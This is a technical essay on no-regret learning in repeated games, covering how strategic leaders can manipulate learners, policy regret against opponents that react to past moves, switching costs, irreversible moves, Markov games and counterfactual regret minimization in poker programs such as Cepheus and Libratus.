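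In some games C is large, so the protection can come slowly. Hartline gives an example in which the leader earns 1 if it plays Up and the learner plays Left, and 0 otherwise. The learner earns a small ε if it plays Right and the leader plays Up, and 0 otherwise. The Stackelberg value is 0, but C is 1/ε. If ε is 0.01, the learner must get its swap regret below 0.001 a round to keep the leader's profit below 0.1. The time needed to guarantee this depends heavily on how the payoffs are scaled. A learner tuned for payoffs between 0 and 1 would need about 700,000 rounds, while one that knew its payoffs never exceeded 0.01 would need about 70.

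Low swap regret is also necessary if a learner has to be safe in every game against a leader. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) proves that if an algorithm has swap regret R on some sequence of payoffs, there is a game in which a leader can earn R/2 more in total than the Stackelberg value allows.

### The price of slower learning

Low swap regret doesn't always mean a higher payoff. Xu, Yachbes and Zhang (2024), in *Hierarchies of No-regret Algorithms*, had multiplicative weights and a Blum–Mansour learner play each other in several games, usually averaging results over 100 runs of 1,000 rounds. One game was the Battle of the Sexes, where both players want to make the same choice but disagree about which. If they match, the player who prefers that choice earns 1 and the other earns 0.1. Otherwise, both earn nothing.

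When both players used multiplicative weights, the first averaged a payoff of 0.49 and the second 0.58. When the first switched to the Blum–Mansour learner, its average payoff fell to 0.36 and its opponent's rose to 0.70. The game is symmetric, so the difference between 0.49 and 0.58 roughly shows how noisy the averages are. But the Blum–Mansour learner also averaged 0.36 in the second player's position, so the drop is probably real.

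Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to learning speed. The Blum–Mansour learner divides each round's losses among its N copies, so at first it learns roughly N times more slowly. The faster player settles on its preferred choice while the slower one is still choosing almost at random, and the slower one then has to go along with that choice. When they raised the learning rate to compensate, the gap nearly vanished, with the first player averaging 0.55 with the Blum–Mansour learner and 0.54 with multiplicative weights.

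Switching to the Blum–Mansour learner had mixed effects in the auctions. In a second-price auction, the switch lowered a player's payoff from 0.02 to 0.01 but raised its opponent's from 0.02 to 0.41. In a first-price auction, it raised both players' payoffs from 0.07 to 0.11. With a higher learning rate, the switch instead raised the player's payoff in the second-price auction, from 0.08 to 0.16. It made no difference in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

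These experiments show the drawbacks low swap regret can have when nobody is trying to manipulate the learner. They don't test whether it prevents manipulation, because neither player was a leader with a plan. A person choosing an algorithm has to guess which kind of opponent it will meet, or at least tune the algorithm's speed.

### Private information and sequences of moves

Ordinary swap regret is defined for games in which each side picks one action from a list. But a buyer with a private value needs a rule for what to bid at each value, and a poker player needs one that covers several decisions in a single hand. Mansour and colleagues found that running a separate low-swap-regret algorithm for each private value isn't enough to prevent manipulation.

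The repeated sale suggests why. Grouping the rounds by value and bid shows only that the seller can't earn more than it would from a buyer whose value it knew. A seller who knew the value would charge all of it, so the limit in the example is 0.7 a round. That is the buyer's whole value, so the limit doesn't protect the buyer.

Finding the right definition took some time because there is no longer only one way to split a mixed strategy into fixed rules. Suppose a buyer has two possible values and bids high half the time at each. The buyer could be mixing "always bid high" with "always bid low", or "bid high only when the value is high" with "bid high only when the value is low". Both mixtures give the same bidding probabilities, but replacing "always bid high" with another rule changes the buyer's behaviour only under the first.

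Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025) define *profile swap regret* in *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*. They divide the average of the two sides' joint play into parts, each with one strategy per side, and add up what the learner could have gained by best responding in each part. Play can often be divided in more than one way, and profile swap regret is the smallest total that any division gives. It is therefore zero if the learner best responds in every part of at least one division. They prove that keeping this regret low is both necessary and sufficient to prevent manipulation in a broad class of two-player games, including those with private information or sequences of moves.

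Computing profile swap regret from the record of a finished game is NP-hard, so no known efficient method works in every case. Yet an efficient algorithm can keep this regret to order √T while playing. A learner can therefore guarantee that nobody is manipulating it, even though an auditor may be unable to measure its regret from the record. The guarantee requires the learner to see the leader's actual moves. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that a learner that sees only the payoff each of its own options would have given must meet a stricter standard, polytope swap regret, which Mansour and colleagues had introduced.

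*Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* (Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler algorithm that controls both profile swap regret and a related quantity, linear swap regret. If the learner's strategies have d dimensions, the only earlier efficient method for general strategy sets had a bound on linear swap regret that grew at least as fast as d⁴√T. The new bound grows like d√T, which is a thousand times smaller at d = 10 if the constants are similar, and the paper proves that no algorithm can improve on that rate in general. However, the new method first has to transform the strategy set into a convenient shape, which may itself be slow.

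### Several learners at once

An online marketplace may host many sellers, each with its own pricing algorithm, while the marketplace's owner acts as the leader. Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) show in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* that the owner may be able to manipulate the sellers jointly even if each has low swap regret.

In their example, two learners and a leader each choose 0 or 1. Each learner earns 1 if it matches the leader, and the leader earns 1 if the learners disagree. Both learners run the Blum–Mansour method with multiplicative weights. They see the same moves from the leader, so they always have the same probability p of choosing 1, but they draw their actions independently. They therefore disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2.

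The leader can keep p very close to 1/2 by alternating between 0 and 1, and then earns almost 1/2 per round. A leader that tosses a fair coin will at times have chosen one number noticeably more often than the other. Both learners then lean toward that number, so they agree more often and the leader earns less. The same happens with any other fixed mixed strategy, so alternating earns more than all of them.

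The gain is small. The proof guarantees only about 0.00001 per round, though a rough calculation for the fair coin gives a figure closer to 0.015. The gain is also measured against the best fixed strategy for playing these particular learners, which is a different benchmark from the Stackelberg value. Still, the gain doesn't vanish in long games, so a guarantee that each learner satisfies separately doesn't imply a guarantee for the group.

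Having several learners can also prevent a leader from getting the outcome it wants. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) gives an example in which two learners earn 1 each whenever they coordinate on either of two outcomes. The leader earns 1 from one outcome and nothing from the other. If the learners start on the outcome that gives the leader nothing, they have no regret about staying there forever, and the leader never gets 1, which is its Stackelberg value under an optimistic definition.

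Collina and colleagues find a remedy. In every round, the learners compute a Nash equilibrium of an auxiliary game built from their own payoffs and the history of play, and each plays its strategy from that equilibrium. If they all follow this procedure, the leader can do no better in the long run than to repeat one mixed strategy. The learners need to know each other's payoffs but not the leader's. An extension keeps each learner's swap regret low even if another learner stops cooperating.

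But nobody knows an efficient way to compute Nash equilibria in general. Collina and colleagues prove that any general remedy faces this difficulty, even one that guarantees only low external regret. They take any two-player game and add a leader. The leader's payoff from each option equals what one of the players would gain by switching to some other action, except for one option that always gives zero. The leader sees the players' probabilities, so it can get more than zero exactly when they are not at an equilibrium. Learners that kept the leader's profit near zero would therefore have to be close to an equilibrium in most rounds, so an efficient way to do this in every game would also efficiently approximate equilibria in every two-player game.

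This obstacle applies to any efficient procedure, so giving the sellers' algorithms more foresight or more ambitious goals wouldn't remove it. It can sometimes be avoided. If the sellers shared secret random numbers, they could act as a single learner, for which low swap regret is enough, though competition rules may forbid such sharing. In repeated auctions of a single item, researchers have found efficient algorithms that several bidders can run without being manipulated.

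## What regret leaves out when the opponent reacts to past moves

External and swap regret both compare a learner's payoff with what it would have earned by playing differently, assuming the opponent's moves stayed the same. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two learners that minimize either kind of regret therefore end up defecting in almost every round, and they miss most of what they could earn by cooperating.

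Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, use these payoffs, with the row player's first.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate | 0.6, 0.6 | 0, 1 |
| Defect | 1, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 |

Defecting earns at least 0.2 more than cooperating in any round, whatever the other player does. Each time a learner cooperates, its regret relative to always defecting grows by at least 0.2, so it can keep its regret low only by rarely cooperating. Over a million rounds, multiplicative weights has an expected regret of at most about 589, so it cooperates in fewer than 3,000 of them on average. Two such learners earn about 0.2 a round each.

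Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Two players who follow it always cooperate and earn 0.6 a round each, or 600 over 1,000 rounds. Each has an external regret of 400, because defecting against the same 1,000 cooperative moves would have earned 1,000. But the other player would have retaliated from the second round on, so always defecting would have earned only about 201.

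Adding tit-for-tat to the learner's list of strategies, as Exp4 allows, would not fix this. External regret compares strategies against a fixed sequence of the other player's moves, and always defecting earns more than tit-for-tat against any such sequence, so a learner that minimises external regret would learn to ignore tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat remembers only one move and doesn't plan, so earning 0.6 here doesn't require an open-ended goal, but it does require a person or procedure that can recognise the rule's value.

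### Policy regret

Arora and colleagues write the loss in round t as a function of all the learner's moves so far, fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ). The comparator for policy regret is then a single action y, played from the start:

Policy regret = E[Σₜ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ)] − min_y Σₜ fₜ(y, …, y).

Against an oblivious opponent, the learner's earlier moves don't affect its current loss, so policy regret equals ordinary expected regret. Against tit-for-tat, no learner can keep both policy regret and external regret low. A learner that always cooperates has no policy regret but an external regret of 0.4 a round. One that has learned to defect has almost no external regret, but its policy regret is about 0.4 a round.

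In zero-sum games, low external regret keeps the learner's average loss close to the minimax value even against an adaptive opponent. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) calls external regret meaningful only against oblivious opponents, which is too strong for these games. External regret falls short when the learner could do better than the minimax value by changing how the opponent behaves.

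### When the first move decides everything

Policy regret is a better measure of success against a reactive opponent than standard regret, but no algorithm can keep it low against every such opponent. Arora and colleagues prove this with an opponent that reacts only to the learner's first move.

Let y be an action that the learner takes with probability p > 0 in the first round. The opponent sets every loss to 0 in that round. In all later rounds, every action has a loss of 1 if the learner played y in the first round, and 0 otherwise. The learner's expected loss over T rounds is p(T − 1), while always playing some other action would have lost nothing. Its policy regret is therefore at least p(T − 1), which grows linearly with T. Its external regret is zero, because all actions have the same loss in every round.

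With many actions, p could be small, but the opponent can instead punish every first move except the one the learner is least likely to make. If there are N actions, the learner is then punished with probability at least 1 − 1/N, so with ten actions its expected policy regret is at least 0.9 per round after the first. An opponent that doesn't know the algorithm can achieve the same bound on average by choosing the safe first move at random.

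A planner with far-reaching goals would be no better placed, since it has seen nothing of the opponent before its first move. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) uses almost the same construction and observes that the only remedy would be "to go back in time and select a different policy". A player who had heard about this opponent from someone who had already faced it would know how to open, but that information comes from outside the game.

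Less extreme opponents can defeat particular algorithms. Suppose the learner runs Exp3, and the opponent runs a copy of it on the learner's past results and sets each action's loss to the probability that the copy now gives it. Arora and colleagues report that Exp3's probabilities settle at equal values, so with ten actions the learner keeps losing about 0.1 a round. If the learner had stuck to one action, the copy would have received only losses from that action and lowered its probability, so the action's loss would have fallen towards zero.

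### Opponents with short memories

Many real opponents forget the learner's older moves. A shop's customers may stay away after a price rise, but a year later they will hardly remember the price on a particular day. An opponent is *m-memory-bounded* if each loss depends only on the learner's current move and its previous m moves. Tit-for-tat is such an opponent with m = 1.

Against these opponents Arora and colleagues turn any ordinary no-regret algorithm into one with low policy regret, simply by slowing it down.

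1. Divide the game into blocks of τ rounds, with τ larger than m.
2. At the start of each block, let the algorithm choose an action, and play it throughout the block.
3. At the end, give the algorithm the average loss of the block as if it were the result of a single round.

Only the first m rounds of a block can reflect what the learner did in earlier blocks. In the rest, the opponent reacts exactly as it would have if the learner had always played the current action, so the block's average is nearly the right number for policy regret. If the original algorithm has regret at most R(J) over J rounds, the slowed version has

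Policy regret ≤ τR(T/τ) + mT/τ + τ.

Longer blocks reduce the error from the opponent's memory but leave the algorithm fewer blocks to learn from. For Exp3 over T rounds, the best block length τ is proportional to T^(1/3), and policy regret then grows like T^(2/3).

If Exp3 plays a million rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat, repeating each choice for a block of 47 rounds, its regret bound is about 42,700, or 0.043 a round. Always cooperating earns 0.6 a round, so the learner averages at least 0.557. It learns to cooperate without knowing that it faces tit-for-tat, or even that the other player retaliates. It still chooses between the same two actions, but now keeps each choice long enough to see how it turns out.

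The same 47-round blocks would do badly against an opponent that remembers ten moves, with the bound rising to about 0.23 per round. Someone who knew the memory length could instead choose blocks of about 350 rounds and lower the bound to 0.087.

### The price of changing one's mind

A cleverer algorithm does not seem able to avoid the slower T^(2/3) rate, even against the simplest opponent with a memory. This opponent adds 1 to the learner's ordinary loss whenever the learner changes its action, for example because moving the customs team to a different lane takes an hour's work. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) proves that if the learner sees only the loss of its own action, no algorithm can do better than T^(2/3), up to a logarithmic factor, even when the ordinary losses are oblivious.

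Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir (2013), in *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries*, explain the idea with two actions whose losses drift up and down together. One action's loss is always lower by T^(−1/3), where T is the number of rounds, so the gap is 0.01 in a game of a million rounds. A learner that stays with one action can't tell whether the other would be better. To detect a difference of 0.01 through the noise, it has to switch on the order of 10,000 times, which adds about 10,000 to its loss. If it switches much less, it is more or less guessing which action is better, and half the time it loses an extra 0.01 a round, or 10,000 over the whole game.

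In this version the losses can drift outside any fixed range. Dekel and colleagues keep them between 0 and 1 with a different random walk, where each round's value adds a random step to the value from some earlier round, not always the previous one. In a game of a million rounds, each value is then the sum of at most about 20 random steps, too few for it to drift far.

With full information and switching costs, regret grows only like √T, because the learner can compare two actions in the same round without switching between them. That advantage disappears if the opponent's memory covers two moves. The opponent can then delay each loss by a round, so that it depends on the learner's previous move rather than the current one. All actions in the current round then have the same loss, so the learner gains nothing from seeing every loss instead of just one.

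The table shows how policy regret grows against each kind of opponent, with the value for a million rounds in brackets. It leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Opponent | Learner sees every action's loss | Learner sees only its own loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oblivious | √T (1,000) | √T (1,000) |
| Oblivious, with a fee for switching | √T (1,000) | T^(2/3) (10,000) |
| Remembers a fixed number of moves, at least two | T^(2/3) (10,000) | T^(2/3) (10,000) |
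| Remembers every move | T (1,000,000) | T (1,000,000) |

After a million rounds, a total regret of 10,000 is an average of 0.01 per round, and a total of 1,000 is an average of 0.001. At the slower rate, a learner would need a billion rounds to reach an average of 0.001.

These figures are growth rates and don't guarantee the regret in a particular game. With two actions and a million rounds, the explicit lower bound of Dekel and colleagues is only about 6. *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (Gan, 2026) has since shown that the best achievable regret grows like T^(2/3) divided by the 2/3 power of a logarithm. For the same numbers of actions and rounds, that is roughly 2,300 before multiplying by an unknown constant. Playing one action throughout each block therefore causes slightly more regret than necessary. Gan's algorithm switches up to four times in a block, at random moments. It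 gives most weight to what it observes just before and after a switch, when the shared drift has had little time to distort the comparison.

Adapting quickly is a handicap against an opponent that reacts to past moves. Dekel and colleagues prove that if an algorithm, such as Exp3, has √T regret in the ordinary game, an opponent can force it to change its action in a large share of rounds.

### Comparators that react, and opponents that bear grudges

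Policy regret compares the learner only with single actions. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues define *repeated policy regret*, which allows comparison with strategies that respond to the history of play and change over time. When two tit-for-tat players meet, each has a total repeated policy regret of at most 0.4, however long the game. The only profitable change is to defect in the last round, when the opponent can no longer retaliate. A player who defects earlier and then cooperates again earns 1 and then 0, compared with 1.2 for cooperating in both rounds.

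With such a rich comparator, no learner can meet the standard unless both the comparator and the opponent are limited. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues prove that three limits are necessary.

- *The comparator must change slowly.* A comparator that may change every round would never lose at matching pennies, where the opponent can make any learner lose half the rounds on average.
- *The comparator must have imperfect recall.* A comparator that remembers everything can count the rounds, and one unchanging strategy can then say "heads in round 1, tails in round 2" and so on. It never has to change, yet it never loses either.
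- *The opponent must have imperfect recall.* Otherwise it can hold the learner's first move against it for good.

The first two restrict only the standard, and a learner's designer can choose a lower one. The third restricts the opponent, which no designer controls. Its proof uses a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the opponent has two additional opening moves. After one, the opponent copies the learner's first move in round 2, and after the other it does the opposite. The opponent knows the learner's algorithm, so it picks the opening that makes it more likely to defect in round 2. It then repeats its round 2 move forever. With payoffs scaled between 0 and 1, the learner averages at most 0.625 a round, while one fixed action from the start would have secured permanent cooperation and an average of at least 0.75.

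This opponent looks back only one round, but it can keep punishing the learner for an old move because it sees that it was punishing in the previous round. The positive result for bounded memory therefore doesn't cover this opponent. That result requires the effect of the learner's old moves to disappear, and limiting how far back the opponent looks doesn't ensure this.

To rule out such grudges, Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues assume that the opponent's memory fades exponentially. If the last L rounds are held fixed, changing earlier rounds can multiply the probability of an action only by a factor between 1 − γ^(L+1) and its inverse, for some γ below 1. They call this condition almost necessary. But their first two algorithms need γ to be at most 1/8 in a two-player game, which is very restrictive. An opponent who cooperates half the time after one history could then cooperate at most about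 57% of the time after any other. This limit excludes tit-for-tat, whose probability of cooperating switches between 0 and 100%.

The first algorithm searches for the strategy that would have done best so far, after adding random noise, and restarts at regular intervals. Its regret grows roughly like T^0.8 if the comparator changes little. Each search requires finding the lowest of many local minima. The algorithm assumes a subroutine that can do this, but the problem may be intractable.

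The second needs less computation because it uses a weaker standard, counting only what the learner would have gained by deviating in a single round and then carrying on as before. That makes the problem linear, so the learner can use the same kind of gradient step the patrol service uses. But the bound grows exponentially with the length of the learner's memory. For two players with two actions each, the factor is 4⁴ = 256 with a memory of three rounds and about four million with a memory of ten.

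The third method treats the last M rounds as a position in a larger game and chooses how often each position and move should occur. It allows stronger reactions, provided that every player looks back at most M rounds and gives each action some minimum probability. A tit-for-tat player who makes occasional mistakes qualifies, and those mistakes also make the effect of a past defection eventually disappear. The opponent must also change its strategy slowly. If the total change is Δ, the learner needs on the order of Δ/ε⁴ rounds to reduce its average regret to ε. With Δ = 1, that is 10,000 rounds for 0.1 and a hundred million for 0.01, ignoring constant factors. There are 4^M positions, so this method also suits only short memories.

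All three algorithms use the opponent's whole past strategy, including what it would have done after histories that never occurred. Few real opponents would reveal this. Against an opponent like tit-for-tat, the slowed-down Exp3 is much more practical because it uses only the results of its own moves.

### Moves that the learner cannot take back

A penalty for switching is a mild example of a lasting state, because the loss from a move depends on where the last move left the learner. The learner can always go back by accepting the penalty, whereas some other moves are hard or impossible to reverse.

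Suppose a learner starts in a room where it loses 0.2 every round. A door leads to a second room and locks behind anyone who goes through it. In the second room the learner loses either 0 or 1 every round, and nothing in the first room shows which. Suppose it goes through after t of T rounds. If the loss in the second room is 0, the learner's regret from waiting is 0.2t. If the loss is 1, its regret from going through is 0.8(T − t). Four times the first regret plus the second is always 0.8T, so however the learner chooses t, even at random, its expected regret is at least 0.16T in one of the two cases, or 1,600 over 10,000 rounds.

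Once the learner is in the bad room, it may learn for certain that it should have stayed outside, but it can't use that knowledge. External regret doesn't include the mistake, because every action in that room has the same loss.

No-regret algorithms handle irreversible actions badly because they try everything. Exp3.P, with the settings used for the customs team, picks an action at random in about 5% of rounds. If one of its ten actions were fatal, it would on average take that action within 200 rounds. Multiplicative weights has a one in ten chance of taking it in the first round. Someone has to remove the fatal action from the list or give the learner another way to find out what it does.

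*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) studies a learner that can ask a mentor questions. The paper notes that standard online learning rules out catastrophe by assumption, because it judges the learner and the comparator in the same states. It proves that a learner can reach no regret even when some mistakes are permanent, provided it can apply the mentor's answers to similar situations, and that the share of rounds in which it asks for help tends to zero. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) explains that without some assumption of this kind, the learner might have to make no mistakes at all, which is impossible even in quite simple settings. The safety in this approach comes from a mentor who already knows which mistakes are permanent, so the learner only needs to know when to ask.

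### Games with changing positions

If the game is reset from time to time, a mistake hurts the learner only until the next reset. The usual model is a *Markov game*, which has a set of states and in which the two players' actions together determine both the payoff and the next state. In the episodic version, the players take H steps, return to the start, and repeat this for K episodes. Regret is measured against the best fixed *policy*, a rule for what to do in each state, played against the opponent's actual policies, so it is only external regret.

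Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020) prove in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* that low regret can still be unattainable. Their example works like a combination lock. At each step the learner sees one of two states and presses one of two buttons. The right button depends on the state and on a secret digit for that step. The opponent scrambles the states in every episode, so they look random whatever the learner presses, and only the payoff at the end shows whether the whole combination was right.

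There are 2^H combinations, and the learner can do little except try them. Any algorithm's regret over K episodes is therefore at least on the order of √(2^H K), or K if that is smaller. Before the average regret can become small, the learner needs roughly a million episodes with 20 steps and about a trillion with 40. The bound holds even for learners that remember the entire history and have unlimited computing power.

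In that game the learner doesn't see the opponent's moves. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022) shows that even a learner who sees them can have regret of order 2^H, or of order K in shorter games, when the game has only a handful of states and the opponent never changes its policy. The opponent's policy depends on everything that has happened in the episode, so the opponent can act as a complicated hidden environment, and learning to respond well is as hard as learning that environment. An opponent that switches randomly among H simple policies, which depend only on the current state, makes learning nearly as hard.

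If the opponent reveals its policy after each episode, Liu, Wang and Jin give an algorithm whose regret against policies that depend only on the current state grows like √K. The exponential bound still applies against policies that use the whole history, even with this information. They also prove that keeping regret low is computationally hard even if the learner knows the rules of the game, the opponent picks at random from a small known set of simple policies, and it reveals its choice each time.

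Learners can get better guarantees against a weaker benchmark, such as the minimax value. For zero-sum Markov games, Tian and colleagues give an efficient algorithm whose average result approaches this value, with total regret against it growing like K^(2/3) over K episodes. The algorithm doesn't require observing the opponent's moves, and its bound doesn't depend on how many moves the opponent has. The learner can therefore avoid being beaten, even where it cannot learn to exploit a weak opponent. Liu, Wang and Jin illustrate the missed gains with a rock-paper-scissors opponent who plays rock for half the games and paper for the rest. Random play breaks even on average, while always playing paper would have won half the games and drawn the others.

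Hidden states can prevent a learner from achieving even the minimax value. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Partially Observable Markov Games* (2022) describes a zero-sum game where the learner knows the opponent's fixed policy and everything else except how the hidden states relate to its own observations. If the learner can't see the opponent's observations and actions, its regret against the minimax value can still be exponential in episode length.

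Here as well, the learner can cope with an opponent's reactions if the opponent's memory is short, at least in principle. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) considers opponents whose policy is a fixed function of the learner's last m policies. Once the learner has kept to one policy for m episodes, the opponent's reply stops changing, and the learner can find out how well its policy performs against that reply.

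The lower bounds on regret in this section apply to every algorithm, regardless of its goals or how far ahead it plans, because the learner lacks information it needs. Planning further ahead doesn't reveal the lock's combination or what is behind the door. These are worst-case bounds within fixed rules, so a system could do better if it started with better guesses about its opponent or found information outside the game. Whether general-purpose agents do either has to be tested by experiment. A person can give a bounded learner the same help by telling it that the opponent forgets, paying for a camera, or locking the door.

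## Does the guarantee hold in large games? Evidence from poker

Everyone knows the rules of poker, and no move can permanently cut off a player's options, because each hand ends after a few rounds of betting and the next starts afresh. The difficulty for a no-regret learner is the number of strategies. If the learner chooses among complete strategies, each stating what to do with any cards after any sequence of bets, it has to keep a total for every one. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) reports that Leduc hold'em, a toy game with six cards, has over 10^86 strategies even without randomising. The regret bound for multiplicative weights would still be only about 0.01 a hand over a million hands, with payoffs between 0 and 1, but no computer could store the totals.

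### A small learner at every decision point

*Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) replaced the one enormous learner with a small one at each decision point. This method is called *counterfactual regret minimization* (CFR). A decision point consists of everything the player knows when it has to act, such as its own cards, the shared cards and the bets so far. Leduc hold'em has only 288 decision points.

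The program plays against itself, so it has access to both players' strategies and can calculate what every action would have earned, including those it didn't take. It scores each action by its *counterfactual value*. This is the expected payoff if the player then follows its current strategy, multiplied by the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices lead to this decision point. That probability leaves out the player's own choices. Ignoring the cards, if a player raises 1% of the time and the opponent re-raises half the time, payoffs at the decision after the re-raise are multiplied by 0.5, not 0.005. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, leaving out the player's own choices lets the program keep learning at points it rarely visits.

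The regret of an action is the running total of how much more it would have earned than the learner's actual mix of actions. Each learner chooses its next mix by *regret matching*, which plays only the actions with positive regret, each with probability proportional to its regret. If the regrets are 4 for calling, 1 for raising and −2 for folding, the positive regrets add up to 5, so the learner calls with probability 4/5 = 0.8, raises with probability 1/5 = 0.2 and never folds. If no regret is positive, the learner chooses uniformly at random among all the actions.

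Suppose that in the next round calling is worth 1 less than folding, and raising is worth 1 more. Relative to folding, the learner's mix is worth 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 1 = −0.6. Calling did 0.4 worse than the mix, raising did 1.6 better and folding did 0.6 better. The regrets for calling, raising and folding become 3.6, 2.6 and −1.4, so the learner now calls 58% of the time and raises 42%.

Regrets can't grow quickly under this rule. The changes in regret, each multiplied by the action's old positive regret, sum to zero: 4 × (−0.4) + 1 × 1.6 = 0. This always happens because the probabilities are proportional to the positive regrets, and the average of the actions' payoffs, weighted by those probabilities, is the mix's own payoff. The changes are therefore at right angles to the existing positive regrets, so by Pythagoras's theorem the sum of the squared positive regrets grows by at most the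 sum of the squared changes. With A actions and payoffs that span a range Δ, this is at most AΔ² a round. After T rounds, no regret exceeds Δ√(AT).

It remains to show that small regrets at every decision point give a small regret for the whole game. Take any fixed alternative strategy σ′ and switch the player from its current strategy σ to σ′ one decision at a time, starting with the first. Each switch changes the payoff by what the player gains at that point, with later play as before, and the learner at that point already tracks this gain. In a single round, the total gain is

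u(σ′) − u(σ) = Σ_I π′(I) Σₐ σ′(I, a) [v(I, a) − v(I)].

Here I runs over the player's decision points, v(I, a) is the counterfactual value of action a, v(I) is that of the current mix, and π′(I) is the probability that the alternative's own choices lead to I. Now add this up over T rounds. Since σ′ is fixed, π′(I) stays the same, and it is at most 1. The rest is an average of the cumulative regrets R(I, a) at that point, which can't exceed the largest of them. So

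Regret ≤ Σ_I max(0, maxₐ R(I, a)).

If there are D decision points, regret matching keeps this sum below DΔ√(AT), so regret per round tends to zero.

The proof requires *perfect recall*, meaning that the player never forgets what it has seen or done. Without it, one decision point can combine situations that the alternative strategy reaches with different probabilities, and the formula no longer holds. *No-Regret Learning in Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Recall* (2012) describes the regret of CFR in games without perfect recall as unknown in general.

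Zinkevich and colleagues tested CFR on a simplified form of limit hold'em, grouping similar cards to leave 57 million decision points. After two billion rounds of self-play, which took less than 14 days on four processors, a perfect opponent confined to the simplified game could win only 0.0022 of a small bet per hand. The general bound after that many rounds is over a thousand times the range of payoffs. A tighter bound exists for poker, but the researchers established how good the strategy was by measuring how much it could lose to that opponent.

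### Solving limit hold'em

In heads-up limit Texas hold'em, two players bet fixed amounts on two private cards each and up to five shared ones. The full game has 3.19 × 10^14 decision points. Bowling and colleagues announced in 2015 that they had essentially solved it with CFR+, a variant of CFR that resets negative regrets to zero after every round. In the example above, folding would have started from 0 instead of −2, so after its gain of 0.6 the player would have immediately begun folding again, about 9% of the time.

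A cluster with 4,800 processor cores ran for 68.5 days and completed 1,579 passes through the game. The researchers then worked out the best possible reply to the resulting program, Cepheus, and calculated its exploitability as 0.986 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand. A player who always folds loses 750 mbb per hand.

"Essentially solved" here means that a lifetime of play is too short to show reliably that Cepheus can be beaten. Someone who used the best possible strategy against Cepheus for 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would play about 61 million hands. Even then, an edge below about 1 mbb could not be distinguished from luck with 95% confidence.

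The CFR theorem covers the average of the strategies from all rounds, but Bowling and colleagues used the last strategy because it was less exploitable. This doesn't weaken the result, since the exploitability calculation allows for every possible opponent. They could also use Cepheus to test older programs. The losses below are in mbb per hand.

| Program | Loss to its worst possible opponent | Loss to Cepheus |
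| --- | --- | --- |
| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 19 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9 |

Polaris narrowly beat professional players in 2008, although a perfect opponent could have won 235 mbb a hand from it. Hyperborean 2009 did slightly better than Polaris against Cepheus, yet was almost twice as exploitable. A program can therefore do well against strong opponents and still be very vulnerable, as KataGo was, to one that targets its weaknesses.

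### Libratus and its overnight repairs

No-limit hold'em allows a bet of any size up to the player's whole stack, which gives the two-player game about 10^161 decision points, more than any program can visit. Developers instead solve a simplified game with a few bet sizes and groups of similar hands. During play, the program treats a $101 bet, for example, as a $100 bet. Any regret bound applies only to the simplified game.

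Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, showed how large the gap can be. Their test program works out the probability of each hand its opponent might hold and looks only one action ahead. Because it plays legal poker, its winnings are a lower bound on the opponent's exploitability. Every competition program they tested lost several big blinds per hand to it, more than it would have lost by folding every time. The year's top three programs had differed by less than 24 mbb (0.024 big blinds) per hand in matches against each other.

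*Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, by Brown and Sandholm, describes Libratus, a program that handles the gap in three stages. First, it uses a form of CFR that samples parts of the game to compute a "blueprint" for a simplified game. The blueprint discards some details about earlier cards to save memory, so it lacks the perfect recall that the standard regret bound requires.

The second stage works out a more detailed strategy during the hand, once few enough possibilities remain. Libratus does this by solving a modified game in which the opponent, whatever cards they hold, may either play on or take the payoff they could expect under the blueprint. The solution should, as far as possible, make playing on no more attractive than taking the payoff. In one small test game, this method lowered exploitability from 41 to 10 mbb. Assuming instead that the opponent had followed the blueprint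 up to that point raised it to 397 mbb, because an opponent can exploit that assumption by playing differently.

When an opponent bets an amount missing from Libratus's simplified game, the program uses the same method to calculate a reply to that exact bet. In another small game, this reduced exploitability to 119 mbb, compared with 1,465 mbb when the bet was rounded. Nobody has to list the opponent's bets in advance, although the rules of poker fix what a bet is and how it affects the payoffs.

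In the first two betting rounds, Libratus still mostly rounded bets and followed the blueprint. The third stage repaired this weakness during its match against professionals in January 2017. Each day the program recorded the professionals' first-round bet sizes. In the evening it picked several that were both common and far from any size in the blueprint, then computed replies to them overnight. Replies that had stabilized enough by morning became part of the blueprint.

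These repairs responded to the opponents' behaviour, but most were not designed to exploit it. Libratus usually computed each new reply without assuming that a player would favour that bet size, so the reply would be sound against anyone. For some repairs it did make that assumption, but it used them only when the opponent chose that size most of the time. The procedure followed a fixed rule, and its only purpose was to improve a poker strategy.

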